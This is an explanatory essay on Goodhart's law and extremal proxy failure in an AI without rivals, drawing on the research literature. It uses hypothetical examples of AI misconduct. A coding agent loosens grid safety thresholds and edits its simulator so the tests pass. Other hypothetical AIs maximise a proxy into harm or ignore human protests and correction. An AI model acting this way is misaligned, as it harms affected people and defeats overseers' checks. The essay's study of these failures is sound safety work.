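# Extremal Goodhart failure in an AI that has no rivals

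## The claim, its premises and its terms

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people turn it into a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a version of the point about British monetary policy in 1975. AI safety researchers apply the law to AI systems that pursue a stand-in for what people want. Extremal Goodhart failure occurs when the stand-in works well under ordinary conditions but stops working once the system pushes the world into unfamiliar ones. Some writers on AI risk fear the worst version of this failure from a single dominant AI. They argue that, with no competitor or outside check, it would pursue a flawed objective so far that the result no longer served the people who set it.

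Suppose a hospital asks an AI to cure cancer. The AI has records of surgeons cutting out tumours, each with a score based on roughly how many cancerous cells remained in the patient. The AI could imitate the surgeons and use a scalpel. It could use a laser, which removes the growth more thoroughly than any surgeon in the records did. Or it could dissolve the patient in acid, which would get the best score because no cancerous cells would remain. The records don't show that this would harm the patient, because no surgeon ever tried it, and among the operations surgeons did perform, a lower cell count went with a healthier patient.

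The hospital can't solve the problem by forbidding everything that is missing from the records, because useful surprises like the laser lie outside past experience, as the terrible ones do. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) trace the promise of very capable AI to the fact that a designer can reward a system for a result, such as curing cancer, without knowing how to achieve it.

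### Goal, proxy and optimization power

The goal is what the people who set the objective want, and it is usually too complex to write down or measure. The proxy is the measurable or learned objective that the AI optimizes instead. In the hospital example, the goal is the patient's health and the proxy is the cell count. Proxies are also common outside AI. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* lists test scores as a proxy for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare and citation counts for good research.

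Optimization power is how strongly an agent can concentrate outcomes on those that its objective ranks highest. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, give this a precise form. They start with a probability distribution $p$ over states of the world, a function $g$ that scores those states, and a number $k$ for the agent's power. At $k = 0$ the distribution stays as it was. As $k$ grows, the expected score never falls, and in the limit all the probability gathers on states whose score is as near to the maximum as one likes. One example is the Boltzmann optimizer, which for a finite set of states $X$ gives each state $x$ the probability

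$$\Omega_k(g,p)(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{k g(x)}}{\sum_{y \in X} p(y)\,e^{k g(y)}}.$$

If two states start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.1, the better-scoring state is about 1.1 times as likely as the other at $k = 1$ and about 22,000 times as likely at $k = 100$. A small scoring error that barely affects the outcome under a weak optimizer can therefore determine it under a strong one.

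The number $k$ measures how hard an agent searches among the states it can reach. Power in the everyday sense also enlarges that set of states. An AI that controls one scalpel can't produce the acid outcome however cleverly it searches, while an AI that runs the hospital can. "Optimization power" covers both, and the difference matters because a rival may limit what an AI can reach without making it worse at searching.

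### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and describes four variants. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for errors that raise the score. In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the world into states where the old relationship no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, an intervention on the system breaks the link, as when a teacher raises grades by altering them. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals exploits the proxy.

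The precise idea behind the extremal variant is that worlds in which the proxy takes an extreme value may differ greatly from the ordinary worlds in which people observed its relationship to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two routes to this. One is model insufficiency: the proxy is a simplification that is roughly accurate in the familiar region, and selection moves the world to where the neglected details matter. A straight line fitted to a slightly curved relationship behaves like this, since the curvature is negligible near the data and large far away. The other route is a change in regime, in which the relationship itself differs from one region to another. Writing $G$ for the goal and $M$ for the proxy, their simple model is

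$$G = \begin{cases} M + x & \text{where } M \le a \\ M + y & \text{where } M > a \end{cases}$$

so that someone who has only ever seen values of $M$ below $a$ can learn the relationship perfectly and still be wrong above it. Their example is the relationship between wind speed and height, which changes above the atmospheric boundary layer.

A basketball example shows the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) imagine drafting players on height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with ability, so the chosen team will play less well than its height suggests, which is regressional Goodhart. Taller recruits are still better on average, so a coach who knows nothing else should keep picking them. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, owed his height to a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and had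 little feeling in his legs and feet. Measuring him more carefully would not have helped the coach, because he really was that tall. Choosing him would be an extremal failure, because the usual connection between height and ability no longer held at his height.

Demski and Garrabrant compare the contrast to the one between interpolation and extrapolation. They infer that an observer may see no sign of the proxy breaking down under weak optimization, and that stronger optimization may then carry the system into a very different domain with little or no warning. They suggest that the variants appear roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial as optimization power increases. If that is right, an AI's good record while it is weak is weaker evidence than one would hope about how it will behave once it is strong.

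Removing rivals eliminates the most obvious source of adversarial Goodhart, but other sources may remain. Demski and Garrabrant note that a search through a rich enough space of options is bound to find some that embody adversarial strategies. Extremal Goodhart can occur without an adversary, so a lone AI can run into it simply by being good at its task.

### An AI without rivals

The usual word for a world without top-level rivals is "singleton". The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency's powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that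 enough agents adopt and enforce on one another.

The claim about Goodhart failure concerns the narrower case of an unopposed AI, one that faces no other agent able to take resources from it, correct it or stop it. An AI that is itself a singleton is unopposed, but one that works for a democratic world republic isn't, because the republic, though it has no rivals, can still switch the AI off.

### The argument and the evidence for it

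With these terms in place, the worry becomes an argument with five premises:

1. The AI's objective is a proxy for what people want.
2. At extreme values the proxy departs from the goal.
3. The departure is harmful, and does not merely disappoint.
4. An AI without rivals can reach those extremes, and will.
5. Nothing outside the AI would stop or correct it.

If all five premises hold, an unopposed AI eventually harms the goal its objective was meant to represent. The premises need different kinds of evidence, and some are much better supported than others.

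Marklund and colleagues argue that human preferences are too complex to codify, so any objective that a developer writes down or trains will be a proxy for them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people choose between pairs of outputs, a neural network learns to predict their choices, and developers derive the reward from its predictions. This premise is hard to dispute, but it is less clear that a finished AI pursues an objective in the way the argument requires. The theorems in the paper concern *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the AI brought them about. Developers often stop training early and then deploy the system with its parameters frozen, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a system does not explicitly optimize a consequentialist objective. They leave to future work whether it behaves as if it did, and when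 that would be dangerous.

Whether proxies depart from goals at the extremes can be studied mathematically, by defining a goal and a proxy and finding where they separate as optimization increases. Experimenters can do something similar with a real system if they have a better measure of the goal to compare against. The theoretical results need careful reading, though. Cross and colleagues model researchers who test an AI's values before deploying it, and they prove that in one of their settings even an extremely strict test admits some value functions that would be disastrous to maximize. They state that this shows only that such functions exist; it does not give a probability that training would produce one.

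The historical record is weak evidence for or against the premise that the departure does harm. Marklund and colleagues report that most examples of reward hacking in the earlier literature, in which an AI exploits a loophole in its objective, are benign, and that developers can typically fix the objective afterwards. But the works they cite for this date from 2015 to 2019 and describe far weaker systems, and they argue that the danger comes from competence. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages on this grid are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. This reduces the number of outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. A less competent agent would struggle to get even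 one change to the code accepted. How far the pattern generalizes depends partly on how likely very large gaps between proxy and goal are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that harm from over-optimization depends on this tail of the error distribution.

The premise that the AI reaches extremes assumes both that it can and that it will. No dominant AI exists to study, so the support has to come from arguments about resources and incentives and from models of what happens when something limits an AI. In one such model, Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a proxy carrying very little information about the goal can still make things better than they were before if something constrains the agent enough. The argument therefore works only if those constraints disappear along with the rivals. It also depends on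 the AI using the freedom it gains. A quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted range of actions, would not reliably take the most extreme option even if it could.

The premise that nothing outside the AI will correct it is nearly true by definition once the AI is unopposed. The open questions are whether any AI would get into that position and whether it would accept correction that nobody could force on it. Bostrom points out that when one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, competitors may overtake it, other states may intervene, some of its people may leave, and the example of more flourishing societies may inspire reform. None of these corrections would operate in a bad singleton. He is writing about societies, so applying his point to an AI with a faulty objective is an analogy, though a fairly close one. Marklund and colleagues propose a different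 kind of correction, in which the designer keeps updating the proxy while the AI acts. With an unopposed AI, this works only if the AI keeps accepting the updates.

The premises about the proxy do not involve rivals. If they are true, a powerful AI with rivals has the same flaw in its objective. The absence of rivals matters only because it affects how far the AI can optimize the proxy and whether anyone can restrain it.

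The argument also doesn't specify how much optimization or how large an error it requires. *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*, a post on the Alignment Forum, separates two readings that are easy to confuse. On the first, every misspecified goal becomes dangerous at some amount of optimization power, which may differ between goals. On the second, a single amount of power is dangerous for every misspecified goal. The first could be true even if a nearly correct objective were safe at any level of power that an AI will ever have. To worry about an actual AI, one needs the more specific claim that it would have enough power to make the errors in its particular objective dangerous.

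### Disappointment, stagnation and harm

The premise about harm depends on distinguishing three outcomes that people often confuse. The mildest is getting less value than expected. Suppose the plan with the highest estimate is expected to deliver 100 units of value and delivers 70, while the runner-up was expected to deliver 90 and would have delivered 65. Whoever chose the first plan will be disappointed but still chose correctly. This is regressional Goodhart, which statisticians call the optimizer's curse.

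A worse outcome is that further optimization brings no further gain. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak Goodhart's law, and they use "strong" for cases in which over-optimizing the proxy harms the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) builds on their definitions. It writes the goal as $G = M + \xi$, where $M$ is the proxy and $\xi$ the discrepancy, and models optimization as keeping only the options with $M > m$ and raising the threshold $m$. In the weak case, $G$ and $M$ become uncorrelated among the remaining options. In the strong case, the expected value of the goal, $\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m]$, falls as $m$ rises, and in the most severe cases it falls to the lowest value $G$ can take.

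The paper also describes a benign case, in which the correlation vanishes but the goal approaches its maximum. In the hospital example, every remaining treatment would cure the patient, so small differences in cell count would no longer indicate differences in health. The loss of correlation alone therefore does not show that anything of value has been lost.

Harm also has to be measured against a baseline. If an AI improves patients' health by ten points and then loses three of them by optimizing further, the strong law has set in, but the patients are still better off than before the AI arrived. Authors obscure the baseline by using "catastrophic" for quite different outcomes. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* uses it to mean that the goal ends up no better than if nobody had optimized at all. Marklund and colleagues apply it to results below a safety threshold, which they set no higher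 than the value available before anyone deploys an AI. Cross and colleagues reserve the unqualified word for cases where the expected value of the goal falls to the lowest level that any state of the world allows. A proof of catastrophe in the mildest of these senses shows only that people end up no better off than they started, and the argument about an unopposed AI needs a much stronger result.

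## Why the option that looks best tends to disappoint

The mildest of the three outcomes above, getting less value than expected, is common even when the estimates are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Selection alone can cause it, even when the proxy is used in familiar conditions.

Suppose a company is choosing between several investments. Let $G$ be the true value of an investment, meaning the value that an analysis with unlimited time and money would find, and let $M$ be the estimate from the analysis that the company can afford. Then

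$$M = G + \xi,$$

where $\xi$ is the error in the estimate. (Its sign is the reverse of the earlier formula, which added the discrepancy to the proxy to get the goal.) For each investment taken alone, the error averages zero. But an estimate can be high because the investment is good or because the error happens to be favourable, and the highest estimate usually owes something to both.

In Smith and Winkler's first example, there are three options, all truly worth 0, and the errors in their estimates are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Each estimate averages 0, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so a company that picks the option with the highest estimate expects to gain 0.85 on average and gains nothing. With four options the gap is 1.03, and with ten it is 1.54. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook figure of about 2 for thirty options.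 The gap keeps growing as options are added, but more and more slowly. It is measured in standard deviations of the error, so doubling the standard deviation doubles the disappointment.

The effect does not depend on the normal distribution. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Call the chosen option $c$ and the truly best option $b$. Then

$$M_c - G_c \;\ge\; M_c - G_b \;\ge\; M_b - G_b.$$

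The left-hand inequality holds because no option is truly better than $b$, and the right-hand one holds because no option has a higher estimate than $c$. The last term averages zero because $b$ does not depend on the estimates. The disappointment on the left therefore averages zero or more.

Disappointment shrinks when the options really differ. If the three true values are $-1$, 0 and 1, the company picks the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment falls to 0.54. If they are $-3$, 0 and 3, it picks correctly 98% of the time and the disappointment is only 0.07. (These figures come from the authors' *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). A simulation error in the original paper had made the curse look weaker, with 0.22 in place of 0.54.)

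The disappointment also shrinks when the options share their errors. Suppose the company is choosing between two equally good options, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case the company will choose an overestimated option. If both estimates rest on the same mistaken forecast, the error shifts them equally and doesn't affect which option the company chooses. The chosen option's estimate is then too high half the time and too low half the time, so it is right on average.

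### Correcting the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value and combine it with what the company knew beforehand. Suppose that true values across investments of this kind follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$, and that the error is normal with variance $\sigma^2$. Bayes' rule then gives the corrected estimate

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M] = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(M-\mu).$$

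The fraction is the share of the variation in the estimates that comes from real differences in value. If it is one half and the average investment is worth 0, an estimate of 2 becomes 1. In the example where every option is worth 0, the fraction is zero and every estimate shrinks to 0. If the assumptions hold, the corrected estimate of the chosen option is correct on average.

When all the errors have the same variance and all the options have the same prior, this correction lowers the company's expectations without changing its choice, because it preserves the order of the estimates. When some estimates are much noisier than others, it can also change the choice. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes ten possible actions. Five are worth 10 each, with estimates that have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth $-20$ each, with estimates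 that have a standard deviation of 100. An agent that picks the action with the highest raw estimate will do worse than one that chooses at random. It will pick a bad action about 90% of the time, because the highest of the five noisy estimates averages about 96.

The correction solves this problem if the agent knows how noisy each estimate is. The ten true values have a mean of $-5$ and a standard deviation of 15. With those numbers, the formula shrinks a noisy estimate of 96 to about $-3$ but hardly changes a precise estimate of 10, so the agent takes a good action.

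The Bayesian remedy is hard to apply because it needs probability distributions, and Ben-Haim asks where those would come from. Econometricians face a similar problem when they test several treatments and adopt the winner. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares ways of correcting the winner's estimated effect. It finds that cross-fitting, which uses separate data to choose a treatment and to value it, does best when the treatments are similar, while resampling methods often do well when the treatments differ moderately. The right correction thus depends partly on how much the treatments really differ, which is one of the things the experiment was meant to find out.

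### Harder selection can still help

Suppose now that true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. The score is then a poor proxy for true value, since half of its variance is noise. The table shows the average result when an agent picks the highest-scoring option from larger and larger sets.

| Options searched | Score of the chosen option | Its true value | Disappointment |
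|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

Disappointment grows with the size of the search, but so does the true value of the option chosen. Of the four agents, the one that searched a million options is the most disappointed and has also done the most good. Its only reason to stop sooner would have been to save the resources the search used.

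This remains true if the error and the goal are correlated, provided that together they follow a joint normal distribution. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, by Adrien Majka and El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, shows that when the goal has variance $a$, the error has variance $b$ and their covariance is $c$,

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \sim \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

as the threshold $m$ grows. With $c = 0$ the fraction is the one in the Bayesian correction. The paper assumes that the goal varies more than the error ($a > b$), which guarantees that $a + c$ is positive. Since $a + c$ is also the covariance between the goal and the proxy, the result has a simple meaning: in a jointly normal world, a proxy that starts out positively correlated with the goal never turns against it. The correlation among the surviving options fades to zero, but the goal keeps rising, which is the benign case.

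The optimizer's curse by itself therefore gives no reason to expect harm from a powerful AI. If the proxy and the goal are jointly normal, the relationship between them is the same straight line at the extremes as everywhere else.

### Goodhart's curse

The company's estimates are wrong only because its analysis is imperfect, but an AI's objective can also be wrong about what is worth having. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law. Under this curse, a powerful agent optimizing a proxy will in effect seek out the places where the proxy exceeds the goal. This requires no ill will, because the agent looks for high scores and some of them come from errors in the proxy. Arbital adds that the agent need not list its options, because gradient ascent, which improves a plan through many small steps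 that raise its score, also selects from an enormous set of possible plans.

Arbital argues that an AI can still have the wrong target even if it knows its objective is only an estimate and applies the Bayesian correction. It distinguishes people's true values, the formal target that developers give the AI as a definition of those values, and the AI's current estimate of that target. As the AI learns more about the world, its estimate gets closer to the target and the errors that come from ignorance disappear, but the target gets no closer to people's values.

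Suppose the developers define human values as whatever a certain procedure would extract from human brains. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it treats human behaviour as evidence and heeds people who tell it that killing the cat is bad. Later it scans a brain in detail and finds that, under the definition it was given, the best outcome is to feed everyone heroin. The AI was cautious only while it was uncertain about its target, and now a person shouting "stop!" gives it no new information.

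If a developer made the AI's uncertainty permanent, the AI couldn't learn from human protests. An AI that avoids everything that might be bad may also never act. Its programmers would be tempted to switch off the caution in cases that seemed safe, and an optimizer would then look for flaws in the definition of "safe".

One could object that the optimizer's curse adds nothing to this worry, because people care about what an AI brings about, not whether the result matches its forecast. Suppose one AI scores every option and takes the highest, while another can only judge which of two options is better. If they rank the options identically, they will do the same things. The first will often get less than it forecast, which can't happen to the second because it makes no forecasts, but it would be odd to call one more dangerous than the other.

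The objection is right about disappointment, as the table above supports, but it depends on the top-ranked option still being the best choice. Arbital's ten actions show that unequal noise can put bad options at the top. And if the formal target is wrong, both AIs will pursue the wrong thing with equal skill. The important questions are how often a high-scoring option is actually poor, and whether this becomes more common as scores rise.

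Arbital acknowledges that nobody had convincingly written out the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse, and credits Scott Garrabrant with observing that the normally distributed case does not fail. Later work has supplied some of those conditions, and much depends on how quickly very large errors become rare (the tail of the error).

### Light and heavy tails

In a normal distribution, extreme values become rare extremely fast. Of the draws that land at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1 in 100 reach five. Heavy-tailed distributions thin out much more slowly. Formally, a random variable $X$ is heavy-tailed if

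$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0,$$

so that its tail eventually lies above any curve that decays exponentially. Power laws, which describe many quantities in economics and in networks, are heavy-tailed.

The tails of the distributions determine how a very high score is likely to divide between true value and error. Suppose an option scores 12, and its score is the sum of a true value and an error with the same distribution. If both are standard normal, a split of 6 and 6 has a probability density proportional to $e^{-36}$, and a split of 12 and 0 has one proportional to $e^{-72}$. The even split is far more likely, so a high score reliably indicates a good option. Now let both have a density proportional to $e^{-\sqrt{|x|}}$, which is heavy-tailed. The even split gets about $e^{-4.9}$ and the 12 and 0 split about $e^{-3.5}$, so the score probably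 comes almost entirely from either the true value or the error. If the error has the heavier tail, it almost always accounts for nearly all of a very high score.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) formalize this in two theorems in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They too model optimization as a rising threshold $t$ on the score. Both theorems assume that the error is independent of the goal.

- If the error has a sufficiently light tail, so that $\Pr(\xi > t+1)/\Pr(\xi > t)$ goes to zero, and the goal has a finite mean and no upper limit, then the expected goal among the remaining options rises without limit. Normal errors meet this condition.
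- If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the definition above) and the goal's tail is thinner by more than a linear factor, then the expected goal among the remaining options returns to $\mathbb{E}[G]$, its average before any selection.

The authors call the heavy-tailed outcome catastrophic in the mild sense given earlier, meaning that the optimizer has achieved nothing. It can't do worse than that if the error is independent of the true value. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, an appendix to the blog post that preceded the paper, proves this by holding the error fixed. An option with that error passes the threshold only if its true value is above a certain level, and keeping only options above a level can't lower their average true value. Since this holds for every possible error, it holds overall.

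If the option that looks best turns out no better than the average option, whether that is acceptable depends on what the average option is like. A language model would behave no better than it did before the training, but when a powerful agent chooses among everything it could do to the world, the average option might be terrible.

Kwa and colleagues also examine a common safeguard. Developers who train a language model on human feedback usually penalize it for departing from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the reward is heavy-tailed, there is always a policy with arbitrarily high expected reward and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy very rarely produces outputs with extremely high scores. If one response in 10,000 earns a reward of a million, the average reward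 rises by 100 while the model's behaviour barely changes. When the goal itself is light-tailed, such a policy can be no more useful than the original model. This result does not require independence, but it shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely raise both reward and divergence.

They also measured the tails of two open reward models of the time, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 outputs of a Llama chat model looked approximately normally distributed, and a deliberate search for text with extreme scores found nothing that would make the trick worthwhile. These results suggest that the two models' errors were light-tailed. The authors warn that the errors were probably not independent of quality and that future reward models may have heavier-tailed errors.

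El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out cases between unlimited success and complete failure, again assuming that goal and error are independent. Suppose the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the error follows an exponential distribution with an average of 0.1, harder selection raises the average goal to about 0.9 and then has no further effect. This is the weak Goodhart's law. If the error follows a power law instead, the average goal first rises and then falls back towards 0.5, its value without selection. During the fall, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the remaining options, which is how the paper defines the strong law. This happens because a poor option needs a larger error to get over the threshold, and with a power law, the larger the error has to be, the further it tends to overshoot, so the worst surviving options tend to have the highest scores.

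El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be in each case, based on the correlation $\rho$ between proxy and goal before selection. If the error has a thick tail, trouble can begin once one keeps less than the top $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ of the options. For $\rho = 0.99$, an excellent proxy by most standards, that threshold is 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If goal and error are normal, a proxy with $\rho = 0.99$ stays informative down to about one option in 50 billion. A developer can't tell from the ordinary correlation which case applies, because it can be the same in both.

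### When the error depends on the goal

The errors in an AI's objective are unlikely to be independent, though assuming so is convenient, because a proxy usually fails for reasons related to the kind of option it is scoring. For example, a human judge's mistakes in grading honest research proposals may resemble random noise, but her mistakes about a proposal written to manipulate her will be systematic.

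If the error depends on the true value, even a light-tailed error doesn't guarantee success. Suppose true values are standard normal. For mediocre options, with values between $-1$ and 1, the error is normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. For all other options, the proxy is perfectly accurate. An option could score 10 because it is truly worth 10, which has a probability of less than one in $10^{23}$, or because it is mediocre and has an error of about 9, which happens a few times in a million. Almost every option with a score that high is therefore mediocre, and as the threshold rises, the expected true value settles near 1. If the error were equally large for every option, the proxy would be less accurate overall, but the expected true value would rise without limit, because excellent options could also get large positive errors and compete with the mediocre ones.

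Selection can also do unlimited damage when the proxy's error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has an average of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but a slightly thicker tail for worse options. As selection on the proxy becomes stricter, the expected goal falls to minus infinity. They call this effect catastrophic too, meaning here that the harm is unbounded. A developer who checked the average and variance of the error separately for good, middling and bad options would find no difference between the three groups.

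Majka and El-Mhamdi give another example, in which the goal can't fall below 0 and averages 1, and large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. The proxy's error follows a power law with exponent $b$ and scale $\eta$, and the expected goal above a high threshold $m$ is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \sim \left(\frac{\eta}{m}\right)^{b-1}.$$

The average goal falls towards 0, the lowest possible value, so this is the strong law in the paper's more demanding sense. According to the paper, the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail (a larger $b$), which seems to contradict the idea that heavy tails are the dangerous ones. But a given threshold is also harder to pass when the tail is lighter. The fraction of options that pass it is also approximately $(\eta/m)^{b-1}$, so an agent that keeps the best-scoring one in 10,000 ends up with an average goal of about one ten-thousandth,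 whatever the value of $b$.

These constructions prove that severe harm is possible when error and goal are related in the wrong way, but not that real objectives have that structure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang come a little closer to a practical case. They simulate a recommender system whose designers have misjudged one parameter, how easily users become attached to what they have already seen. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the designers' measure has a correlation of 0.8 with users' actual satisfaction. Yet the algorithm that scores best on that measure delivers a satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the algorithm that is best for users. The model is very crude, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang say it is not compelling evidence about real systems, but they did not put the heavy-tailed error in by hand. It arose from the feedback between the recommendations and the user.

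### A much larger search

An AI that can consider far more options than any person or company will encounter much more extreme errors in its proxy. If those errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, the highest-scoring of a trillion options will be better than the highest-scoring of a thousand. If they are heavy-tailed and independent, the extra search is wasted. The extra search can leave people worse off than no selection at all only when the errors are related to the goal.

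A small change to the normal example shows how abruptly examining more options can turn a good outcome into a disaster. Suppose one option in a billion is a disaster worth $-100$ that the proxy scores at 20, while all the others behave as in the table. An agent that examines 1,000 options has about a one in a million chance of finding a disaster, and it will typically choose something worth about 2.3. An agent that examines a trillion options will find about a thousand disasters. The best-scoring ordinary option it finds will score about 10, so it will almost certainly choose a disaster. Both agents use the same proxy, and developers who tested it on a million random options would most likely have seen only harmless noise.

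Random testing can't rule this out, because a test of n options will probably miss errors much rarer than one in n. Developers can search deliberately for high-scoring failures, as Kwa and colleagues did, but an AI that searches better may find failures they missed. The AI's own intelligence won't necessarily help either. A capable agent can correct for noise in its estimates, but if its formal target really does assign a disaster a score of 20, the agent won't treat that score as an error.

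## How a proxy and its goal come apart at the extremes

Selection does serious harm when a proxy's errors are largest on bad options. Most of the examples above assumed that pattern. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show how it can arise by itself when resources are limited and the objective omits something people care about. An AI can then raise its score by taking resources from whatever the objective omits, so the highest-scoring states are those where the omitted things have lost the most resources.

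### A world of limited resources

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$. Each number measures a feature that people care about, such as health, leisure or clean air. The goal $G(s)$ rises whenever any one feature rises and the others stay the same.

Each feature $i$ has a lowest possible value, its floor $b_i$. Each state also has a cost $C(s)$, which rises with every feature, and a state is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$. The zero is a convention. With a budget of 100, for example, $C$ is the amount spent minus 100. The AI can increase every feature at once until the budget runs out, but after that, increasing one feature means decreasing another.

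The proxy $M$ depends on only $J$ of the $L$ features and rises with each of them. The AI starts from the current state of the world, moves continuously through possible states, and eventually brings the proxy arbitrarily close to its highest possible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the route.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designer's goal is the sum of four features: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the features can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designer rewards the system only for revenue and engagement quality. As the system optimizes for these two, the sum of all four rises at first, then levels off and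 falls quickly. They tried every pair of features as the proxy, and each time the designer eventually ended up worse off than at the start.

If no feature can go below zero, the best use of the budget gives 5 to each feature, for a total of 20. The proxy is highest when revenue and engagement get about 7.07 each and the other two features get nothing, which lowers the total to 14.1.

### Why every omitted feature falls to its floor

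Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the AI settles into a final state, every feature the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value there. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the recommender system has settled into a state where the proxy is as high as possible but content diversity is still above its minimum. Reducing diversity slightly would leave the proxy unchanged, because the proxy doesn't include diversity, and would free some resources. The system could use those resources to increase ad revenue, which would raise the proxy. This contradicts the assumption that the proxy was already as high as possible. The same reasoning applies to any other omitted feature.

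The system will reduce diversity even if its objective does not penalize diversity, as long as diversity uses something that could go towards revenue. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) had already written informally, in *Of myths and moonshine*, that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables will often set the others to extreme values. The theorem strengthens "often" to "always", but only by assuming that every feature uses some resource. If a feature people care about takes up no resources the AI could use, the AI has no reason to change it.

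This assumption is much more plausible for less capable systems, because the more an AI can do, the more things it can use as resources. A recommender system has no use for a farmer's wheat field, so it will leave the field alone even though its objective doesn't mention wheat. An AI that could buy land and build data centres on it might find a use for the field.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state, with the omitted features at their floors, may not even be suboptimal. If those features matter little, or if their minimum levels are acceptable, people may be happy with the trade. Showing that an AI does harm by minimizing everything its objective omits therefore requires a further premise about how bad that state is.

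### Happiness and beauty

The philosopher Sven Neth examines that premise with an example that has only two features. Let $x$ be the amount of happiness in the world and $y$ the amount of beauty. The goal is their sum, $G = x + y$. Neither can fall below 0, and the budget is

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20,$$

so each extra unit of a feature doubles what that feature costs. Because high levels are so expensive, it is best to divide the budget evenly. That gives $x = y = \log_2 10 \approx 3.32$, for a total of 6.64.

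Now suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the people in charge tell an AI to maximize happiness alone. The proxy is $M = x$. The AI pushes beauty down to 0, where it still uses $2^0 = 1$ unit of resources, and puts the remaining 19 into happiness. This gives $x = \log_2 19 \approx 4.25$, and since beauty is 0, the total is also 4.25.

Whether this counts as harm depends on where the world started. People have lost 1.75 if it started at $(3, 3)$, which is worth 6, but gained 0.25 if it started at $(2, 2)$, which is worth 4. In both cases they end up with far less than the 6.64 they could have had.

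On one possible route from $(3, 3)$, the AI first uses the unspent budget to increase happiness without changing beauty. Once the budget runs out, it can increase happiness further only by reducing beauty.

| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | Total (the goal) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

By the third row, the proxy has reached 94% of its maximum and people are exactly as well off as when they started. All of the net harm comes from adding the last quarter of a unit of happiness, which removes two units of beauty. Each small gain in happiness removes more beauty than the one before. When the two features are equal, the loss of beauty equals the gain in happiness. At $(4, 2)$ the loss is four times the gain, and just before the end it is 19 times the gain. A person would have stopped long before then, but an AI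 that maximizes the proxy has no reason to stop, because it gives beauty no weight.

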